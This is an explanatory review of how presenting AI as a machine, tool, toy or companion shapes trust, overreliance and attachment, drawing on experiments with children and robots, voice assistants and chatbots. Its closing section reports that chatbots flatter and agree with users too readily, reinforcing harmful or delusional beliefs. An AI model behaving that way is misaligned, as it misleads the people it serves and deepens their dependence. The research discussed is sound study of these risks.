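# How presenting AI as a tool, toy or companion affects trust and dependence

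## What framing, overtrust and dependence mean

Socially capable AI systems are robots, toys and chatbots that converse, respond to feelings and behave like social partners. Children use them in talking toys, voice assistants and classroom robots, and adults use them for work, advice and company. People's beliefs about such a system depend partly on how it behaves and partly on how it is described, whether in its own words or by other people. Framing is the way a system is presented to its user, through a label, an introduction, an explanation, marketing or the system's own way of speaking.

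Suppose a father gives his seven-year-old daughter a small talking device that answers questions, tells stories and asks about her day. He could tell her that it is a computer program that strings likely words together, has no feelings and makes mistakes without detecting them. He could tell her that it is handy for spelling and animal facts. He could give it a silly name and a past as a retired pirate, and invite her to play along. Or he could say that it is her new friend. The device and its mistakes are the same in each case. The question is which introduction lets her keep the benefits (answers, practice, fun and possibly some comfort) while limiting misplaced reliance, where she acts on a wrong answer or depends on the device for care it cannot give.

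### Four ways to present one device

Telling the girl about the program and its likely words is a machine frame, a presentation that explains how the system works and what it lacks. Telling her about spelling and animal facts is a tool frame, which explains what the system is useful for. The two frames give the user different information, though people often confuse them because both sound sober beside the word "friend". Many people know what a microwave oven is for but not how it heats soup, and knowing only its purpose is little help when it malfunctions.

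Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested the machine and tool framings separately. They made short videos presenting large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as machines, tools or companions. In the machine video, the narrator explains that the program calculates a probability for every word it might add next, then picks one of the likelier candidates. In the tool video, the same narrator describes uses such as summarising, brainstorming and interview practice, and gives advice on wording a request but none on checking the answer. In an experiment with 470 American adults, those who watched the tool video reported more trust in the models' results than those who watched the companion video (4.77 against 4.31 on a seven-point scale). The machine group and a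 group that saw no video fell in between. So calling AI "only a tool" may not work as a caution, and some listeners could take it as a recommendation.

A toy frame presents the system as a plaything or as a character in shared pretence, like the retired pirate. This fits Clark and Fischer's theory in *Social robots as depictions of social agents* that a social robot depicts a social agent, roughly as a puppet depicts a character, and that people can play along with the character while knowing it is a puppet.

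A companion frame presents the system as a friend or social partner. Chen and colleagues tested a strong version, in which a narrator compares using a language model to "talking to a close friend who truly cares about you" and ends by calling the models "social and intelligent beings". A father who tells his daughter that she can chat with the device when she is bored uses a milder version, because he presents the device as company but doesn't claim that it cares about her. Findings about the strong version may not apply to the milder one.

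### How a frame reaches the user

The shortest way to frame a system is a label, such as "assistant" or "buddy" on the box. An adult's introduction conveys more, and an adult can also explain the system during use, for example by stopping after a wrong answer to show how it came about. The system can also describe itself as a program or a pal. Its conversational style can frame it too, even without any description. A relational style uses warmth, first-person feeling and promises of support. A device that greets the girl with "I missed you" is acting as a companion, whatever the label on the box.

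Most people first encounter these framings through marketing. Chen and colleagues quote the website of Replika, a chatbot advertised as "The AI companion who cares". Grammarly presents its writing software as a tool by promising faster and clearer writing.

Transparency means telling the user that the system is a machine and which human capacities it lacks. It overlaps with the machine frame but, unlike that frame, doesn't require explaining how the system works. A company can add it to any presentation. For example, a companion app can open with a notice that the user is talking to a machine.

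These channels can contradict one another. The father explains the program to his daughter once, but the device tells her every afternoon for a year that it missed her. An experiment that varies only the introduction tests one channel and leaves the others unchanged. It is also hard to vary just one thing. The companion video by Chen and colleagues showed the language model as a robot figure, while the machine and tool videos showed it as a plain box, so the images differed as well as the words.

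Users also do not necessarily follow the marketing. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 heavy users of Replika and of ChatGPT, which its maker positions mainly as an assistant for tasks, and interviewed 30 such users at length. Some people confided in ChatGPT about their feelings, and some used Replika as a writing assistant. The study included only people who spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, so it cannot show how common these uses are among the wider public.

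### Trust, reliance, closeness and dependence

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the act of following what a system says. Raees and Papangelis (2026) base their review of 22 experiments, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, on this distinction. Researchers measure reliance by watching what people do, because a questionnaire about trust can miss it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain that reliance can differ from trust because people also rely on a system to save time or effort. A tired parent, for example, may act on a chatbot's answer about a fever while half doubting it. In a second experiment by Chen and colleagues, the choice of video made no detectable difference to how often people agreed with a chatbot's answers overall.

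Users can trust a system's accuracy, believing that its answers are right, and they can trust its honesty and goodwill, believing that it does not mislead them and that it serves their interests. The girl relies on the device's accuracy when she asks how to spell "rhinoceros" and on its goodwill when she tells it a secret. Its correct answers about animals are no evidence of what the manufacturer does with her recordings. Questionnaires often fail to separate these kinds of trust. Chen and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with the statement "I trust the results from LLMs", which is about accuracy, so their trust scores cannot show whether the companion video made anyone think better of the system's intentions. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system's accuracy, honesty or care for the user warrants, and a person can overtrust a system in one of these respects while judging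 the others sensibly.

Closeness is a felt bond with the system. It needs to be measured separately from belief that the system has a mind, because users can feel very close to a system without strongly believing that it has one. The users Manoli and colleagues studied formed deep attachments to their chatbots while denying that the chatbots had "real" human qualities.

Emotional dependence is needing the system for comfort or company in a way that harms the user or crowds out other people. A girl who says goodnight to a device but still spends time with her brother may simply be close to the device. If she stops visiting friends because she would rather talk to it, she has begun to depend on it. Ibrahim and colleagues make a related distinction between overreliance, which consists of particular failures of judgment, and overdependence, a lasting pattern in which the system replaces a person's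 own judgment or learning. Either can occur without the other, so an afternoon of quiz questions may measure reliance well but cannot detect dependence. They define the emotional kind by "inappropriate attachments", which leaves open who decides what is appropriate. Harm to the user and lost time with other people are easier to observe than whether an attachment is appropriate.

### Why less trust is not always better trust

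*The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting a system's incorrect output and underreliance as rejecting its correct output, and says that underreliance can do as much harm. Calibrated trust avoids both because it rises and falls with how trustworthy the system is in the matter at hand.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Three users each decide which answers to accept. A good decision is accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.

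| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 77 | 18 | 95 | 79 |
| B | 72 | 6 | 78 | 86 |
| C | 38 | 2 | 40 | 56 |

User A overtrusts the AI, accepting 96% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. A barely distinguishes between them, and makes one fewer good decision than someone who accepted every answer without reading it. User C undertrusts the AI, accepting only 2 wrong answers but rejecting 42 right ones. User B is the best calibrated of the three, accepting 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones.

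Readers cannot see this from the total column alone. B's total of 78 looks about right for a chatbot that is correct 80 times in 100, but someone who accepted 78 answers at random would have the same total. That person would accept about 62 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and would make 66 good decisions, compared with B's 86.

Counting only the errors is no better, since it ranks C first by ignoring the right answers C loses. Compared with B, C avoids 4 wrong answers and loses 34 right ones, so C's caution is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 8.5 times the damage of losing a right one. That may well be true for doses of medicine, but it surely isn't for the names of dinosaurs.

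A fall in trust therefore doesn't by itself show better calibration. An alarming introduction might make A behave like C, who accepts 16 fewer wrong answers but also 39 fewer right ones. A good explanation might make A behave like B, who accepts 12 fewer wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones. Both changes would lower acceptance, and probably also scores on a trust questionnaire.

In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), the less people trusted an AI assistant, the more of its correct advice they turned down. The correlations between trust and this underreliance were between −0.74 and −0.90, but they come from pooling users at each level of trust, so they look stronger than they would for individuals. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with help from AI systems missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt correct help and dropped a correct answer for a wrong one 1.7% of the time. They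 also took agreement between AI systems as a sign of truth. When two systems gave the same wrong answer, teams switched from a correct answer to a wrong one more than 10% of the time.

The table leaves out what the users thought beforehand. If A already believed 70 of those 77 right answers, A was mostly agreeing with the chatbot and hardly relying on it. In 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, researchers dealt with this by asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines the outcomes that count in such experiments. When the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, switching is correct reliance on the AI, and keeping the first answer is incorrect self-reliance. When the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, keeping the first answer is correct self-reliance, and switching is overreliance. The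 method works less well for a seven-year-old who has no idea of the answer, because her first answer is a guess.

### Why a talking machine seems to have a mind

Anthropomorphism means attributing human thoughts, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Animism means treating a lifeless thing as alive, as young children sometimes do with machines. Animism can occur without anthropomorphism, since a child may think a robot is alive in the way a worm is, without attributing human thoughts or feelings to it.

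Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, in *On seeing human* (2007), proposed a theory of when people anthropomorphise, based on three factors. The first is available knowledge about humans. People know much more about being a person than about being a smart speaker, so they reason from what they know. Small cues can prompt this, and Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an article on Epley's research, gives eyes and a voice as examples. The second factor is the wish to predict and explain what a thing will do, and the third is the wish for company.

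*Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) collects tests of whether wanting to predict a thing's behaviour leads people to see it as humanlike. In a survey, the more often people's computers broke down, the more of a mind they attributed to them. The cause could run either way, since people who already think their computer has moods may notice more breakdowns. The experiments are stronger evidence. Participants attributed more mental states to gadgets and robots that behaved unpredictably than to predictable ones. In another study, experimenters paid randomly chosen viewers to predict a robot's behaviour, and those viewers saw it as more humanlike than unpaid viewers did. People also felt that they understood a thing better after writing about it in human terms, although Waytz leaves open whether they did.

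These results suggest that a machine's mistakes won't necessarily stop people from seeing a mind in it. If a device gives the girl two different answers to the same question, it might seem more like a person to her unless she has another way to explain the inconsistency. Presenting the device as a machine could give her one. Presenting it as a companion encourages her to see a mind in it, because it brings to mind what she knows about people and also offers company. These predictions are inferred from the theory, and the experiments behind it predate language-model chatbots, which combine a human manner of speaking with unpredictable output and constant availability.

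Anthropomorphism is also distinct from overtrust. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who watched the companion video rated language models higher than everyone else on cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47 out of seven) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62). But viewers of the tool video reported the most trust in the answers.

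## What children believe about machines that talk

For almost a century, psychologists have been asking children what they believe about the things around them, first about clouds and bicycles and later about robots. Their findings suggest that when a father tells his seven-year-old that her talking device is "just a machine", she may already know that, and may still believe it has feelings.

### Piaget's animism and its critics

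In the 1920s the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget interviewed children about which things are alive and which can know or feel. He asked questions such as whether the sun is alive or whether a bicycle knows that it is moving, and followed each answer with "why?". He described four stages. Up to about age 6 or 7, children called a thing alive if it was active or useful in any way. They then limited life to things that move, including bicycles and clouds. From about 8 they counted only things that move by themselves, which excluded bicycles but not the sun or the wind. From about 11 they considered only animals, or animals and plants, to be alive. Piaget concluded that young children do not yet separate mind from matter.

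Later researchers found that children's answers depended heavily on the method. As Waxman and Medin point out in *Experience and Cultural Models Matter*, young children look animistic in Piaget's interviews but answer differently in other tasks. This is partly because of the word "alive". By about 5, children know that plants grow and reproduce as animals do, yet they don't consistently call plants living things until about 7, so a child who misuses the word may still know a good deal about living things.

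Susan Carey argued in *Conceptual Change in Childhood* (1985) that young children lack biological knowledge but reason sensibly from the little they have. A four-year-old who doesn't know what blood or breathing is for can only compare a new thing with people. Christine Massey and Rochel Gelman (1988) showed 3- and 4-year-olds photographs of unfamiliar animals, statues and wheeled vehicles, and asked which could go up a hill by themselves. The children mostly chose the animals, although some of the statues looked more like familiar animals than the real ones did. This suggests that preschoolers can tell living from lifeless things in many cases, and make mistakes mainly when they lack the relevant knowledge.

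### Why robots are a hard case

A face, self-directed movement and biological life usually go together. A dog has all three and a spoon has none, but a robot dog has a face and moves by itself without being alive. *Robots and Rodents* (Jipson and Gelman, 2007) asked 3-, 4- and 5-year-olds and adults about items that differed in whether they were alive, had a face and showed behaviour. The questions covered biological, psychological and perceptual properties, as well as those of manufactured things. According to the summary in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), 4- and 5-year-olds rarely gave the robotic dog biological properties but did give it psychological and perceptual ones. A child of that age could believe that the robot sees and thinks while denying that it grows.

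The two kinds of belief also respond to different evidence. Somanader (2008), in *Children use appearance and origin of motion to categorize robots*, showed preschoolers one of three robots that differed in how closely they resembled a living thing. The more lifelike the robot's behaviour, the more often children said yes to questions about its psychology, but their answers about its biology and mechanics stayed the same.

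Children's responses to robots can be mixed. The magazine The Psychologist describes an experiment in which children met a real dog and Aibo, Sony's robot dog. They judged the real dog to be more alive, and they prodded the robot and picked it up as they would an object. In a similar comparison cited by Kahn and colleagues, 76% of children still gave the robot dog some moral standing, compared with 86% for the living dog. The researchers asked, among other things, whether it would be OK to throw the robot in the garbage. Kahn and colleagues concede that a child might also object to throwing away an expensive computer, simply because it would be wasteful.

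### Robovie and the closet

Kahn and colleagues designed their study partly to avoid that problem. Ninety children, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15, spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels. Robovie greeted each child by name, talked about coral, asked for help with a ball in its way and requested a hug, which 94% of the children gave. During a guessing game, a second experimenter came in and said that Robovie had to go into the closet. Robovie protested that this was unfair. The experimenter replied, "You're just a robot. It doesn't matter to you." Robovie said that this hurt its feelings and, at the closet door, that it was scared of the dark. The researchers then interviewed each child for 50 minutes.

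| Children's answers about Robovie | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is intelligent | 93% | 73% | 70% |
| It has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| It can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| I could trust it with a secret | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Putting it in the closet was not all right | 57% | 70% | 37% |
| A person cannot own it | 13% | 20% | 10% |

Over half of the children (54%) objected to putting Robovie in the closet, compared with 98% who objected to shutting a person in a closet and none who objected to storing a broom there. On a stricter test, which required children to apply their judgment to other countries and justify it by fairness or harm, 31% condemned what happened to Robovie and 74% condemned the same treatment of a person. Hardly any of the children thought it was wrong to own or sell Robovie. Most of them saw no conflict between being property and being sad.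 The 15-year-olds were more sceptical, but three in five still thought Robovie could be a friend.

The closet scene also presented the children with two conflicting frames. The experimenter said that nothing mattered to the robot, the robot contradicted her, and 60% of the children then said that it had feelings. Because every child heard both sides, the study cannot show how much each one influenced their answers. Children who never heard the robot plead might have answered very differently.

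A hidden operator controlled Robovie throughout, because no robot of the time could have kept up the conversation. When the interviewer suggested that a person at a nearby computer was in control, 81% of the children disagreed. Language-model chatbots now hold such conversations without an operator, so this limitation matters less than it did, although most chatbots, unlike Robovie, have no body.

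The robot Robovie complimented each child on their "orange" shoes, which were not orange, and 58% of the children did not correct it. In the interview, 37% attributed this to politeness or awkwardness, and one child had not wanted to "embarrass him". Treating silence as belief would therefore have overestimated how much these children trusted the robot's eyesight.

### Voice assistants and vacuum cleaners

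In *The minds of machines*, Flanagan, Wong and Kushnir (2023) asked 127 children aged 4 to 11 about two household devices, the Alexa voice assistant and the Roomba robot vacuum, and about Nao, a small humanoid robot that few of them knew. The children watched a video of each machine, about 20 seconds long, and then answered questions such as whether it has feelings. A "no" scored 0, and a "yes" scored from 1 ("a little bit") to 3 ("a lot").

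Their answers fell into three clusters: experiences such as hunger, pain and fear; mental abilities such as thinking and knowing good from bad; and whether it was wrong to hit the machine or yell at it. For mental abilities, Nao averaged 1.19 and Alexa 1.06, which the researchers treated as equivalent, while Roomba averaged 0.66. For experiences, Nao (0.83) scored well above both Roomba (0.35) and Alexa. A voice without a body was apparently enough to suggest thinking, but much less so pain or fear. All of these scores are low, with the average child granting the machines about "a little bit" of a mind.

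Scores fell with age. The score for mental abilities dropped by 0.16 points per year, or about 1.1 points between the ages of 4 and 11. Older children had also used more such devices, but exposure made no detectable difference once the researchers took age into account. Living with Alexa therefore probably won't correct a young child's beliefs by itself.

The scores for moral treatment were the highest of the three and nearly the same for every machine (1.92 for Nao, 1.95 for Alexa and 1.84 for the Roomba). Children who saw little mind or feeling in a Roomba still thought it was wrong to hit one. Some may have been repeating a household rule about not breaking things, which is the same difficulty as with the robot dog and the garbage.

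Flanagan and colleagues also described a machine doing what someone had programmed it to do, and asked children whether it had to do this or could choose to do something else. Depending on the machine, 54% to 58% of the answers were that it could choose. The odds of that answer fell by about 37% with each extra year of age. This is a problem for presenting AI as a machine, which relies on the word "programmed", because a five-year-old can accept that people programmed a device and still think it can choose what to do. Sixteen children who seemed confused by the word or asked about it were given a definition, and 13 of them then said that the machine could choose, compared with about half of the rest. The definition clearly didn't convince most of these children that the machine had no choice, but the comparison doesn't show that it made them more likely to say it could choose, since they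 were the ones who understood least to begin with.

### A category between person and thing?

Kahn and colleagues asked the children in the closet study whether Robovie was a living being. About 14% said yes and 48% said no. The other 38% would not commit to either answer, and one of them called Robovie "half living, half not". The researchers took this as a sign that such robots may form a new category of being, though they call the idea highly speculative. *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction* (2011) had already named the idea. The researchers compare the question with asking whether an orange object is red or yellow. Both answers are partly right, but orange is its own colour.

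The children may instead have been playing along, as the psychologist Herbert Clark's theory of robots as depictions would suggest. Kahn and colleagues reply that the children held to their views for an hour, even when the interviewer challenged them, and acted in keeping with what they said. They also cite an experiment in which Rachel Severson asked 7- and 10-year-olds whether they had to pretend that a robot dinosaur could feel. The children said they had to pretend about a stuffed dog but not about the robot. Pretending and believing may be harder to separate than this result suggests, however. Severson and Carlson (2010) describe imagination as a continuum from picturing what another person feels to inventing a character, and a child talking to a robot could be anywhere along it.

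A more damaging objection is that the questions produce the category. Cooke and Severson, in *Are robots animate or inanimate?*, note that much of the research relies on children's answers to direct questions. A twelve-year-old who knows that Robovie is a machine but has just heard it beg may well answer "half" when asked whether it is a living being, because neither "yes" nor "no" fits what she saw. She might say this even if she never uses such a category outside the laboratory. Piaget's interviews had much the same problem. In most other studies, older children and adults readily say that robots are lifeless machines, so the 38% may be due in large part to this particular robot and its plea.

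The results from Flanagan and colleagues fit a more modest account, in which children credit each machine with the abilities it displays. The properties that went together for Alexa differed slightly from those that went together for Nao or the Roomba, which would be surprising if children had one ready-made concept of a robot. Children's unprompted behavior would be better evidence, and Cooke and Severson studied the pronouns children use for robots. Which account is right matters little for framing, though, because both sides accept that many children think a manufactured thing can have feelings.

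### Whom children believe

Believing that a machine has feelings is different from acting on what it says. Psychologists study the latter through selective trust, the tendency to believe some informants over others. In the usual experiment, two people name familiar objects, and one gets the names wrong, calling a ball a shoe, for instance. Each then uses a different made-up word for an object the child has never seen, and the experimenter asks the child what the object is called. By age 4, children generally choose the word used by the person who was right before.

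Young children's trust depends on familiarity and friendliness as well as accuracy. *Choosing Your Informant* (Corriveau and Harris, 2009) compared children's trust in a familiar and an unfamiliar teacher. When the familiar teacher made mistakes, 3-year-olds trusted her almost as much as before. Four-year-olds trusted her less, and the drop was clearest among 5-year-olds. *When Do Children Trust the Expert?* (Landrum, Mills and Johnston, 2013) found that preschoolers often believed a nice person with no expertise over a mean expert. Friendliness can therefore still outweigh expertise at 4 or 5, when accuracy starts to outweigh familiarity, and these experiments don't identify an age at which friendliness stops mattering.

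Brink and Wellman (2020), in *Robot Teachers for Children?*, ran the test on 3-year-olds with machines instead of people. The children preferred the word given by a robot that had been accurate, especially if they thought the robots had minds. When the informants were plain machines without social features, the children did not favour the accurate one. This suggests that a machine frame may not sharpen judgment at that age. Seeing a mind in the robot went with paying more attention to its record, possibly because 3-year-olds think of being right or wrong as something that people do.

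By age 5, children can apparently tell which source is accurate without mistaking the machine for an animal. In *People Do Not Always Know Best* (2023), Baumann and colleagues showed children an accurate robot and a person who made mistakes. Five-year-olds chose to learn from the robot, while 3-year-olds showed no clear preference. The 5-year-olds also knew that a robot has mechanical parts inside, but the 3-year-olds were unsure.

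*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) reviews two findings that seem to conflict. Older children are less inclined than younger ones to see machines as human, but more likely to trust the information machines give. School-age children are also more sceptical than adults of a robot that has made mistakes, and increasingly so as they get older. These findings could both be true if older children think machines are generally reliable but trust them much less after a visible error. If so, a child can stop believing that a machine has feelings and still come to rely on its answers more.

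Adults tend to find very human-like machines unsettling, but a human-like appearance may not put younger children on their guard. In *Creepiness Creeps In*, Brink, Gray and Wellman showed 240 people aged 3 to 18 either a machine-like robot or a very human-like one. Only those older than 9 found the human-like robot creepier.

All the experiments on accuracy use mistakes that children can easily spot, such as the wrong name for a ball. Mistakes in daily life are harder to spot. A girl who asks a chatbot why volcanoes erupt gets a fluent answer whether it is right or wrong, and she can't trust the chatbot less for an error she doesn't notice.

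### Children and language-model chatbots

Most of the work so far used robots with scripts or hidden operators. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026) reviewed 35 studies from 2022 to 2025 in which children used chatbots built on language models. In 20 of them, children formed some kind of social tie with the chatbot, for example by treating it as a teacher, a teammate or a close friend. In 12, children explained breakdowns in human terms and supposed that a silent chatbot was tired, scared or even dead. This fits Epley and colleagues' theory of anthropomorphism.

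Eight of the studies reported what Jayathilake and Ma call "dual consciousness". A child correctly says that people programmed the chatbot, then asks it what its favourite colour is or whether it is happy. Jipson and Gelman found a similar split with a robotic dog, but the reviewers interpret this one as a willing suspension of disbelief. Here too, children may differ in how much they are pretending.

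It is unclear whether the youngest children hold this double view. The review reports parts of it in children under 7 in its findings, but describes it as largely absent at that age in its discussion. The evidence can hardly settle the question, because few of the studies included children under 6, many did not report exact ages, and the reviewers assigned any study with a wide age range to every stage it covered. Most of the studies were also short, often a single session.

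In ten studies, children humanised chatbots that appeared as non-human characters, such as an emu, a tree or a lagoon. Jayathilake and Ma infer that conversation alone may be enough to prompt this. If so, giving a chatbot a robotic face or a plain box for a body would do little to prevent it. However, none of these characters was presented as a machine, and children may have humanised them because they seemed like characters in a story.

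*Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 23 children aged 5 and 6. Each child made up stories with Fluffo, a cartoon red panda that ran on GPT-4, and with a parent, and then with both together. About half started with the parent. Afterwards the children answered yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and the parent could do, which gave a score out of five for each kind of ability.

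| Kind of ability | Fluffo | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving (seeing, hearing) | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Feeling (happiness, sadness) | 3.57 | 4.86 |
| Imagining (pretending, joking) | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Knowing (understanding, learning) | 4.44 | 4.85 |

The scores look far higher than the "little bit" of mind that Flanagan and colleagues found, but these children were younger on average and had talked with the system, whereas the children in Flanagan's study had watched a short video. The researchers had also introduced Fluffo as a character who lived in the nearby mountains, so a child who says that Fluffo can be sad may be describing the story, as she would if she said that a bear in a picture book is sad. The questionnaire answers don't show whether the children meant the character or the system.

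During the sessions the children wore caps that shine light through the scalp to measure blood oxygen, a rough sign of brain activity. Kim and colleagues focused on several areas, including one near the front of the brain that is active when people think about other minds. When children were alone with Fluffo, those who credited it with more perception showed more activity on the right side of this area (a correlation of 0.68). With a parent present, the relation reversed (−0.66). The researchers suggest that a parent helps the child make sense of the chatbot, leaving the child less to work out. That is plausible, but the session with both parent and chatbot always came last, when Fluffo was no longer new, and the analysis includes at most 18 children. An exploratory analysis also linked this brain activity to feeling scared, but the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons.

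Of the 20 children who answered a question about whom they would like to tell stories with next time, ten chose Fluffo and the parent together, six chose Fluffo alone, three chose the parent alone, and one didn't know. Having a parent there did not seem to spoil the fun, which is encouraging for any way of presenting AI that relies on an adult explaining things along the way.

Ozturk and colleagues studied trust by having 115 children, from second grade to high school, build their own chatbots. The children used sliders from 1 to 3 to set how confident a chatbot should sound and how openly it should explain its limits. High school students chose less confidence and more openness than younger children did. Average confidence settings were 2.68 in elementary school, 2.62 in middle school and 2.29 in high school, while the averages for openness were 2.18, 2.28 and 2.59. Younger children also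 put more weight on a chatbot's manner and character. One pupil told a teacher that the class's story-based chatbot shouldn't be trusted because the character had eaten other people's picnic. This is a sensible judgment about goodwill, but it has no bearing on whether the chatbot's answers are accurate.

Some middle school pupils had another idea of trust, that a chatbot is trustworthy if it does what it was meant to do. They built 34 chatbots on hobby topics and designed ten of them to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One pupil, who had built one of these ten and one serious chatbot, called both "pretty trustworthy" for this reason. A researcher who had asked these children only whether they trusted their chatbots would have learned little from a yes about whether they believed the answers.

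The age differences are tentative, because the elementary pupils attended a summer school, the middle schoolers a two-day camp and the high school students an online course, and the two older groups had only 24 and 15 members. A result that may matter more for framing comes from surveys the two older groups completed before and after their courses. In both groups, understanding of AI and awareness of its errors rose considerably, but agreement with the statement that they sometimes treat chatbots as if they had human feelings or thoughts did not fall. It rose slightly, though not by a statistically reliable amount. This was a single question, and it concerns how students treat chatbots more than what they believe about them. But these students had spent hours learning how the systems work and watching them fail, which presents AI as a machine far more strongly than a father's introduction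 does.

### What a denial of life would change

Suppose the father now tells his daughter that the device is not alive. She will probably agree, since at seven she likely thought so already, but she may still ask it that evening whether it was lonely while she was at school. Her belief that it can be lonely rests on different evidence from her belief that it is lifeless. It comes from how the device behaves, and the device keeps talking. Framing the device as lifeless may therefore not change her belief that it has feelings. To change that belief, her father would have to talk about feelings specifically.

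Her reliance on the device's answers could also change separately from her belief that it has feelings. If the pattern Ozturk and colleagues describe in older children holds for her, she may stop believing that the device gets lonely and trust its spelling more than before. Experiments that change what children hear about a robot can test both predictions, provided they measure belief in feelings and acceptance of wrong answers separately.

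## The case for presenting the system as a machine or tool

When the girl asks her device whether it was lonely while she was at school, supporters of the machine frame would want her father to answer before the device does. He would tell her that it is a program and doesn't get lonely, and that a company made it and decides how it behaves. This advice rests on four premises. The first is that nobody should deceive users about what they are talking to. The second is that the belief that a machine has feelings, or is loyal to its user, is false or at least unsupported. The third is that this belief leads people to trust the machine too much and grow too attached to it. The fourth is that a plain description weakens the belief and has little downside for the user.

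Someone could accept the first premise and still doubt the last, because a true description may not change how people behave. The view's best-known defenders rely on different premises and disagree about how much companionship a machine may offer.

### What counts as deception

In September 2010 two British research councils held a retreat on robotics, where people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences drafted five rules for those who design, sell and use robots. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) republished the rules with their original commentary. The fourth rule has two versions. The "semi-legal" version forbids designing robots in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users, and adds that "their machine nature should be transparent". The narrower version for the general public forbids only using the illusion of emotions and intent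 to exploit vulnerable users.

The commentary is more permissive than either version suggests. In it, the group welcomed robot toys that give comfort and "even a form of companionship" to people who cannot keep pets, and accepted that a robot may sometimes give the impression of real intelligence. The group mainly feared that a manufacturer would tell an attached owner that the robot had needs, and then charge for meeting them. The girl's device could tell a story in a silly voice under the rule, but it could not announce that it was hungry and that her father could feed it for £3 a week.

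The group wanted anyone who owns or uses a robot to be able to "lift the curtain", a phrase from *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it is. This is weaker than a duty to tell them. The group suggested bar-codes, or a register where a parent could look up what a robot does. It admitted that this rule was the hardest to phrase. A register might help the father, but it would do little for his daughter because she doesn't know there is anything to look up.

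Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to simulated feeling even when nobody is being exploited. In *Alone Together* (2011) she argues that simulated feeling is never feeling, even if simulated thinking may count as thinking. She describes an elderly woman, upset because her son had broken off contact, who stroked a robotic seal called Paro and consoled it for being sad. The woman seemed comforted, which troubled Turkle because the seal could not understand her. The British rule would probably permit this use of the robot, since nobody was taking advantage of the woman.

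Whether the seal deceived the woman depends on what she believed. An adult who knows how a chatbot works can enjoy hearing "I missed you" without believing it, which is why some writers compare robots with stage magic. The deception argument is therefore strongest for young children, people with dementia and anyone new to the technology. For an informed adult, Turkle must also argue that comfort from something that cannot care is worth less than it feels, and many lonely people would dispute that.

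### Property, control and conversation

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who helped write the British rules, is more concerned with who takes the blame when a machine does harm. In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, Bryson (2016) recalls that the academics at the retreat agreed that the greatest moral hazard arises because robots are charismatic and many people are eager to invest their own identity in them. She thought the resulting confusion would let companies and governments present robots as responsible for human lives, or even as surrogates for them.

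Her essay *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) argues that because people own robots and determine their goals, directly or indirectly, the owners and makers must answer for what the robots do. She argued that people should not owe anything to a machine they own, and that treating machines as persons diverts attention and resources from real people. Despite the title, she was not recommending cruelty. The fifth British rule applies the same idea by requiring that someone be legally responsible for every robot. Boden and colleagues modelled it on car registration, because a British car has a registered keeper, while dog and cat owners did not have to register.

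This may be the most useful thing the word "tool" conveys to a family. If the device tells the girl that a mushroom is safe to eat, blaming the device makes no sense. Her father can complain to the manufacturer, but he also has a duty of his own as the owner. The British commentary gives the example of a parent who buys a robot to play with a child and may need to supervise.

In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist known for his work on user interfaces, rejects the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. A digital camera sets the focus and exposure by itself, but the photographer chooses the picture and can override the settings. Shneiderman wants designers to build "supertools" of this kind instead of machine teammates and social robots. He has often pointed out that banks gave early cash machines names like Tillie the Teller and later dropped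 the names. The example is less persuasive now, because people want only money from a cash machine, whereas millions have chosen to talk to chatbots.

A tool can converse. A satellite navigation system speaks to drivers, and few of them wonder whether it has feelings. If the girl's device were consistently presented as a tool, it could still take turns, remember a question and make jokes, but it would not claim feelings or loyalty by saying things like "I missed you".

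Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, takes roughly this position. In *Seemingly Conscious AI Is Coming*, he warns that existing technology, combined with some that will mature in two or three years, could produce a system that convincingly imitates consciousness while having none. He still wants AI to be a "helpful companion", but without that illusion. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Microsoft promises an "AI companion" that will be "a personal and creative sounding board" and also "subordinate, controllable". Turkle would object to presenting AI as a companion even with this transparency, though the British group might not.

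### Does the belief do the damage?

The third premise is that seeing feelings or loyalty in a machine causes overtrust and attachment. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) describes how this could happen with chatbots. Fluent, apparently empathic answers encourage people to treat the system as a social partner and confide in it. The relationship is lopsided because the user discloses things while the system has nothing at stake and cannot be held to account. Chatbots also tend to agree with people too readily, which can reinforce harmful or delusional beliefs. Training contributes to this because developers reward models for answers that people perceive as warm and empathic. As the model adapts to what the user likes, its answers draw the user further towards what it reinforces.

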